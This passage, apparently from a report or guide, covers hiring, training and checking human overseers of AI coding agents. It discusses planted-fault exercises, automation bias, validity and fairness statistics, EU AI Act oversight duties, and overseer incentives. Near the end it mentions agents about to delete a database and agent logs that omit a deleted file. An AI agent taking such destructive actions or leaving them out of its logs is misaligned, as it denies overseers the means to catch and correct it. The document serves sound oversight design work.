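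The theory also suggests a type of exercise that people can't complete by copying the AI. Suppose an agent has correctly reported that a trial in athletes doesn't show whether a sports drink helps people who seldom exercise. People can simply agree if asked whether the report is right, but to say which change to the trial would alter the conclusion, they have to think about who took part. Learning rules of this sort may also have lasting benefits. Trattner cites studies in which lessons or a podcast on how to assess claims about medical treatments still helped people a year later, whereas the effects of correcting particular false claims faded within weeks or months.

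The most direct countermeasure is to schedule regular work without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task and having them record their own view before they see the agent's answer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) compares such practice to pilots flying without the autopilot, but gives no figures on how quickly pilots' skills fade or how much flying preserves them, so any timetable for overseers is a guess. Half a day every two weeks would take up 5% of a full-time job. Overseers should spend that time on work that exercises the judgment they need to catch faults, such as planning an analysis or deciding what a contract needs to cover.

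### A sample training schedule

The schedule below is for someone who will watch an agent and audit its work. "Tested" means a study has compared people with and without the training, or before and after it. None of those studies involved overseers of AI agents at work, so even the tested elements need checking on the job.

| When | What the overseer does | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | Completes several typical tasks without the agent | Participants in the Berlin experiments began this way, but no group went without it | Extrapolated |
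| Day 1, afternoon | Learns this model's known weaknesses, including cases that only look like them | Stringham and colleagues: 18 of 20 people got better at predicting errors | Tested for predicting errors; extrapolated for catching them |
| Day 2, morning | Reviews 40 recorded outputs with planted faults of every known type | Bahner and colleagues; Reichenbach and colleagues | Tested in a simulated control task |
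| After each planted fault on day 2 | Learns what the fault was and which evidence would have exposed it | Jones and colleagues; *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* | Tested for trust in chatbots and for spotting AI text |
| Day 2, afternoon | Chooses the one check most likely to expose a hidden fault in each of 30 short tasks | Trattner's theory; missed defects in *Looks Fine to Me* | Extrapolated |
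| Day 3, morning | Repairs incomplete instructions and questions weak answers | Clerc and colleagues | Tested with school pupils, two days later |
| Day 3, afternoon | Takes over from an agent that fails without warning | Manzey and colleagues on returning to manual work | Extrapolated |
| Every week | Meets a few planted faults in live work, with an explanation of each | Airport practice; Mitchell and colleagues | Extrapolated |
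| Every two weeks | Works for half a day without the agent | Bainbridge's argument; Mitchell and colleagues | Extrapolated |
| When the model changes | Repeats the first afternoon and the second morning with the new model's mistakes | Differences between models in Stringham and colleagues | Extrapolated |

The second morning is the part to keep if time is short. At about four minutes each, the 40 outputs take a little under three hours, plus time for the explanations.

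An employer can test whether the training carries over to unfamiliar faults by leaving one type of fault out of the course, then planting it alongside the practised types in each overseer's work after one month and again after three. Overseers who catch only the practised types have learned to recognise examples and need more work on choosing checks. The employer should also count how many sound outputs the overseers reject. If Puppart and Aru had counted only the wrong suggestions that the Estonian pupils rejected, the training would have looked slightly more effective.

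## Building and checking a selection programme

Suppose a software company has 60 candidates for 12 posts overseeing its coding agents. The overseers will mostly audit finished code changes. The company could interview everyone, hire the 12 people it likes best and rely on training to teach them any skills they lack.

The one good record of what happens when an employer ignores test scores comes from 1943, when the US Army Air Forces admitted 1,311 pilot cadets on a first-come, first-served basis. Eaglestone, Damos and colleagues (2022), in *Selection in Aviation*, report that 23% of them graduated from advanced training, compared with 63.4% of cadets chosen in the usual way in the following years. The two groups trained at different times, so selection may not explain the whole gap. But among the 1943 cadets, who trained alongside each other, none of the 150 with the lowest scores graduated,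 and those in the bottom third had three times as many accidents as those in the top third.

Airlines get much of their financial return on selection from avoiding failed training. Eaglestone and colleagues calculate that one airline programme returned more than €450 for each euro spent on selecting beginners, but about €28 for each euro spent on selecting licensed pilots. The software company's course takes three days, so better selection would save little on training. The benefit would have to come from the faults that better overseers catch.

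### From 60 candidates to 12 overseers

| Step | Who takes it | Time per person | How the company uses the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | All 60 candidates | 40 minutes | Pass mark, which about 45 people reach |
| Work sample with seeded faults | The 45 who passed | A little over 3 hours | Ranking, with a minimum score |
| Attention-control tests | The same 45 | Under 9 minutes | Adjusts the ranking, at half the weight of the work sample |
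| Probation | The 12 people hired | 3 months | At least 20 of 50 seeded faults caught |

The 45 is an assumption, and the company would have to see how many people actually pass.

The knowledge test comes first because it is cheap and because people who can barely program probably miss most faults, as the few beginners in *Looks Fine to Me* did. It has a pass mark instead of a ranking because expertise beyond the intermediate level made little difference in Anthropic's data on Claude Code. Candidates could read 20 short task descriptions and, for each, choose the example most likely to expose a hidden defect.

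To set the pass mark, experienced reviewers can estimate how many of the 20 questions a person who is just good enough for the job would answer correctly. If they say 12, the company should set the mark a little lower, because wrongly rejecting a good candidate is a worse mistake than giving a weak one an extra half-day of testing. A candidate who would get 60% right in the long run has a 40% chance of scoring below 12 on the day, but only a 13% chance of scoring below 10.

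The work sample carries the most weight because it most resembles the job. Candidates review 48 recorded changes, 24 of which contain a fault. On the assumptions used earlier, 24 faults give a reliability of about .70. Everyone should see the same changes in the same order, with a break in the middle. It would be fair to pay candidates for that much work.

The company should rank candidates on sensitivity (d′) rather than on how readily they raise an alarm, because it can teach new overseers when to raise one. It should also set a minimum score, in case there are too few good candidates to fill the posts. On a test with 24 faulty and 24 sound changes, someone who guesses will score above 0.6 about one time in twenty, so 0.6 is a reasonable minimum. If only ten people exceed it, the company should leave two of the twelve posts empty.

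Among candidates who meet the minimum standard, ranking by score improves selection much more than setting another pass mark. If the work sample has a validity of .35, hiring the top 12 of 45 candidates would raise expected performance by 0.43 standard deviations. Passing the top half and choosing 12 of them by interview would raise it by only 0.28 if the interview did not improve prediction.

The attention tests come after the work sample in this programme, although employers usually give cheaper tests first. The benefit in the Navy studies was too small to justify rejecting anyone on attention alone, so the attention tests have no cut-off score. Everyone who finishes the work sample takes them on the same day.

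Probation is the last selection step, and performance during it is the criterion for checking the earlier steps. The company plants about four faults a week in each overseer's work, or about 50 in three months, which gives a reliability of about .83. Overseers should know that faults are being planted. The software has to remove each planted fault after the overseer's decision, or the company will ship it to customers.

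A minimum of 20 faults out of 50 balances the risk of failing a good overseer against the risk of passing a poor one. An overseer who catches half of all faults in the long run has a 6% chance of falling short, and one who catches 30% has an 8% chance of reaching the minimum. One or two of the 12 will probably fall short. Anyone who does should get more training and a fresh set of faults before the company decides whether to keep them. The company should also check how many good changes each person rejected, since someone could reach 20 by rejecting nearly everything.

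### What a second predictor adds

The next calculation uses assumed validities, because nobody has measured these tests against the performance of people overseeing AI agents. Suppose the work sample has a validity (r₁) of .35, the attention tests have a validity (r₂) of .25, and the two correlate .40 with each other (r₁₂). The validity of the best combination, R, is:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

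R² = (.1225 + .0625 − .07) ÷ .84 = .137, so R = .37

Adding the attention tests raises validity from .35 to .37. It would rise to .43 if the two predictors were uncorrelated, so their correlation removes most of the potential gain.

Weighting both scores equally gives a validity of .36, while counting the work sample twice gives .37, practically the same as the best weights give. The two-to-one rule is also safer than weights fitted to a few dozen people, which partly reflect chance.

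With a validity of .37, the 12 people hired would catch about 57% of faults on average, compared with 50% for people picked at random from those who passed the knowledge test. The attention tests account for only about four more faults caught in every 1,000, though that may still be worth nine minutes per candidate. The Navy results don't rule out that the attention tests' true validity is .14 instead of .25. In that case the tests would add nothing, because their overlap with the work sample would by itself produce a validity of .14 (.35 × .40).

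### How many people a validation needs

After probation, the company can compare its overseers' hiring scores with the faults they caught, but 12 people are far too few to learn much from. If the observed correlation were .35, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from −.28 to .77.

The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that a study would find a statistically significant correlation four times out of five if the true correlation were as large as expected. The number of people needed is approximately:

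n = 3 + (2.80 ÷ z)², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

| Expected correlation | People needed | Years at 12 hires a year |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | 85 | 7 |
| .24 | 134 | 11 |
| .20 | 194 | 16 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for this company. Range restriction would shrink a validity of .37 among candidates to about .20 among the people hired.

Smaller organisations can pool their data if they use the same work sample and plant comparable faults. Eleven companies of this size would have 132 new overseers between them in a single year. They should compare each person with others in the same company before combining the results, or a company with easier code would appear to have better overseers. Pooling also means that more people see the test, so the companies should keep some items back.

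A company on its own could give the work sample to its existing overseers, which provides results sooner but doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. It could also give every candidate a new test, leave the scores out of hiring decisions, and look at them only after probation. This avoids range restriction from the new test itself. The 1943 experiment was similarly informative because the Army Air Forces could see what became of people it would normally have rejected.

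Until it has enough data, the company has to rely on how closely the work sample resembles the job. A correlation among only 12 people, whether low or high, is not enough reason to drop a test or to trust it.

### Fairness

A hiring procedure has adverse impact if it selects people from one protected group, such as women or Black applicants, at a much lower rate than others. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US hiring guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

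The Navy's qualifying scores for air traffic control fall well short of this. Burgoyne and colleagues analysed the scores of more than 329,000 enlisted personnel who took the military's ability battery from 2014 to 2022.

| Group | Qualified for air traffic control | Ratio to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Black sailors | 25% | .43 |
| White sailors | 58% | |
| Women | 31% | .60 |
| Men | 52% | |

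The people tested had already joined the Navy, so the figures don't show how the test affects all applicants. Burgoyne and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the battery's emphasis on acquired knowledge, which depends on schooling and family circumstances. The armed forces have some leeway under the rules, but an ordinary American employer whose test has adverse impact has to show that it has looked for alternatives and that the test is valid and relevant to the job.

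Strict cut-offs increase adverse impact. Suppose one group scores half a standard deviation lower than another on average. If the pass mark lets through 85% of the higher-scoring group, it will let through about 70% of the other, a ratio of .83. If it lets through only 20% of the higher-scoring group, it will let through about 9% of the other, a ratio of .45. This is another reason to use the knowledge test as a low threshold and to rank people on something closer to the job, such as the work sample. The work sample may also have adverse impact, so the company should compare the groups at every step.

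The company can't draw conclusions from one round of hiring. If 40 of the candidates are men and 20 are women, hiring nine men and three women gives hiring rates of 22.5% and 15%, a ratio of .67. Replacing one of those men with a woman makes the rates equal. It should add up its results over several rounds, and look first at the knowledge test, where the numbers are largest.

A test that is good enough for hiring may not be suitable for other decisions. FAA researchers advised against using AT-SAT for placement, which means assigning people to particular posts after they are hired. Similarly, if the software company wanted its highest scorers to oversee its riskiest agents, it would be making a second selection, which could have its own adverse impact. It would need evidence that high scorers do especially well with those agents.

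Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. Withdrawing them would not repeal the ban on tests with unjustified unequal effects, which is set by statute, so employers would still have good reason to keep the same records.

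### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the oversight of high-risk AI systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page is mainly about how developers design and supply these systems. The people assigned to oversee one must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
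- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

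Neither article names a test or a minimum score. A record of the seeded faults a person has caught would be reasonable evidence of competence, and better than a certificate of attendance. The provision on automation bias requires little, since people can be aware of the bias and still succumb to it. In the Berlin experiments, most of those who had only been warned about it did succumb.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them as follows:

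| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product-safety law, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |

Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also weakened a separate duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure it.

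Official standards that would spell out the requirements are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, which covers developers' quality management.

Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories, although an agent that controls a safety function in a power grid could qualify. The rules are more likely to apply to the company in the example through its own hiring. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, so if the company used AI to screen its 60 candidates, it would need a competent person to oversee that system too.

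### How programmes fail

A selection programme can stop working without anyone noticing, because the company never sees how the people it rejected would have done. The FAA used AT-SAT, an aptitude test for air traffic controllers, for years before anyone compared applicants' scores with whether they later became certified. The company's existing records usually contain the warning signs.

| What goes wrong | How it shows | What to do |
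|---|---|---|
| The work sample is out of date | New hires catch the old model's faults but miss the current one's | Replace some items whenever the model changes |
| Candidates have been coached or have seen the items | Hiring scores rise from round to round, but probation scores don't; candidates do much better on old items than on new ones | Retire leaked items and give everyone the same practice material |
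| There are too few seeded faults | People's scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered faults barely agree, and rankings change every month | Plant more faults, or combine several months |
| The seeded faults are too easy | Nearly everyone catches more than 90% | Remove the easiest ones |
| Overseers recognise planted faults | They catch most of the planted faults but few real ones that surface later | Use real mistakes from recorded runs |
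| Nobody can link hiring scores to performance | The first validation study stalls | Give each candidate one number for all records |

Coaching can be legitimate. If candidates practise finding faults in code and get better at it, both their hiring scores and their performance in probation should rise. A rise in hiring scores alone is worrying, but with 12 hires a year it will take several rounds to detect. Comparing scores on old and new items can reveal a leak within a single round.

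### What selection cannot fix

Even a perfect test can only identify people who would do the job well under the right conditions. Some of the 12 overseers may notice that an agent is about to delete a database but have to find a manager before they can stop it. The probation records would show these cases as faults that overseers noticed but didn't stop in time. Giving overseers the authority to stop an agent themselves costs less than hiring better overseers, and the law will require it for high-risk systems in Europe.

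Workload can also cancel out the benefits of selection. The programme is meant to raise the average hit rate by about seven percentage points, but the company could easily lose more than that if each overseer has to review twice as many changes in the same time. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and about six on those in which they missed it. The company can measure the effect of workload by varying the number of agents per overseer and comparing the share of planted faults the overseers catch.

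Incentives become a harder problem as agents improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. Suppose reading a change carefully takes an overseer $2 worth of effort and raises the chance of catching a fault from 20% to 80%. The company pays a bonus for every change that turns out to be right.

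If one change in ten is faulty, careful reading raises the chance of earning the bonus by six percentage points (.10 × .60), so the bonus has to be at least $33 to make the effort worthwhile. If one in 200 is faulty, careful reading raises that chance by only 0.3 points, and the bonus has to be at least $667 for every correct change. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this result. When pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

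Planted faults can solve this problem because the company controls how common they are. If it plants a fault in one change in 25, a bonus of $83 for each one caught is enough (2 ÷ (.04 × .60)). A careful overseer would earn an average of about $2.70 per change, however good the agent became. The company would have to deduct something for false alarms, or overseers could earn the bonus by rejecting everything.

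These models assume that people make an effort only when it benefits them. Many overseers also care about doing their job properly, so the real figures should be lower. Experiments do suggest that incentives matter but are hard to get right. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that participants who were not rewarded for checking an AI's advice tended to accept it, even when their own judgment would have been better. The joint results of human and AI improved when bonuses targeted the cases where human judgment should add most. But the bonuses also made the work more mentally tiring, and participants finished fewer tasks. Some relied less on the AI even where it was clearly better.

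Wharton also recommends using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which work to check. The software company could let agents handle routine changes with only spot checks and have overseers concentrate on changes to payments or access rights.

The work may also be too dull or seem too pointless for good people to keep doing it well. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, had little contact with the students or each other, and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

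The researchers then changed the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the task more stimulating, and a feature for sharing examples gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted whether their work mattered, with good reason, because the lecturer used their comments to update the assistant only once. The study is small and didn't measure how many faults the tutors caught. Still, an employer can easily tell overseers what happened after they reported a fault, and a hiring test can't replace that feedback.

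Interfaces can also hide the evidence an overseer needs. In the Microsoft study of recorded agent runs, the gap between the best and worst summaries was 26 percentage points. This is nearly four times the improvement expected from the whole selection programme, though different tasks may explain some of the gap.

Some faults leave no trace in anything the overseer can see. If an agent's log omits a deleted file, even the best of the 12 overseers will miss the deletion. The company can find such faults by counting how many overseers catch each planted fault. If overseers catch half of all faults on average, the chance that all 12 miss a typical one through bad luck is about 1 in 4,000. So when all 12 miss a fault, the company should check whether the screen showed any sign of it before blaming the overseers.
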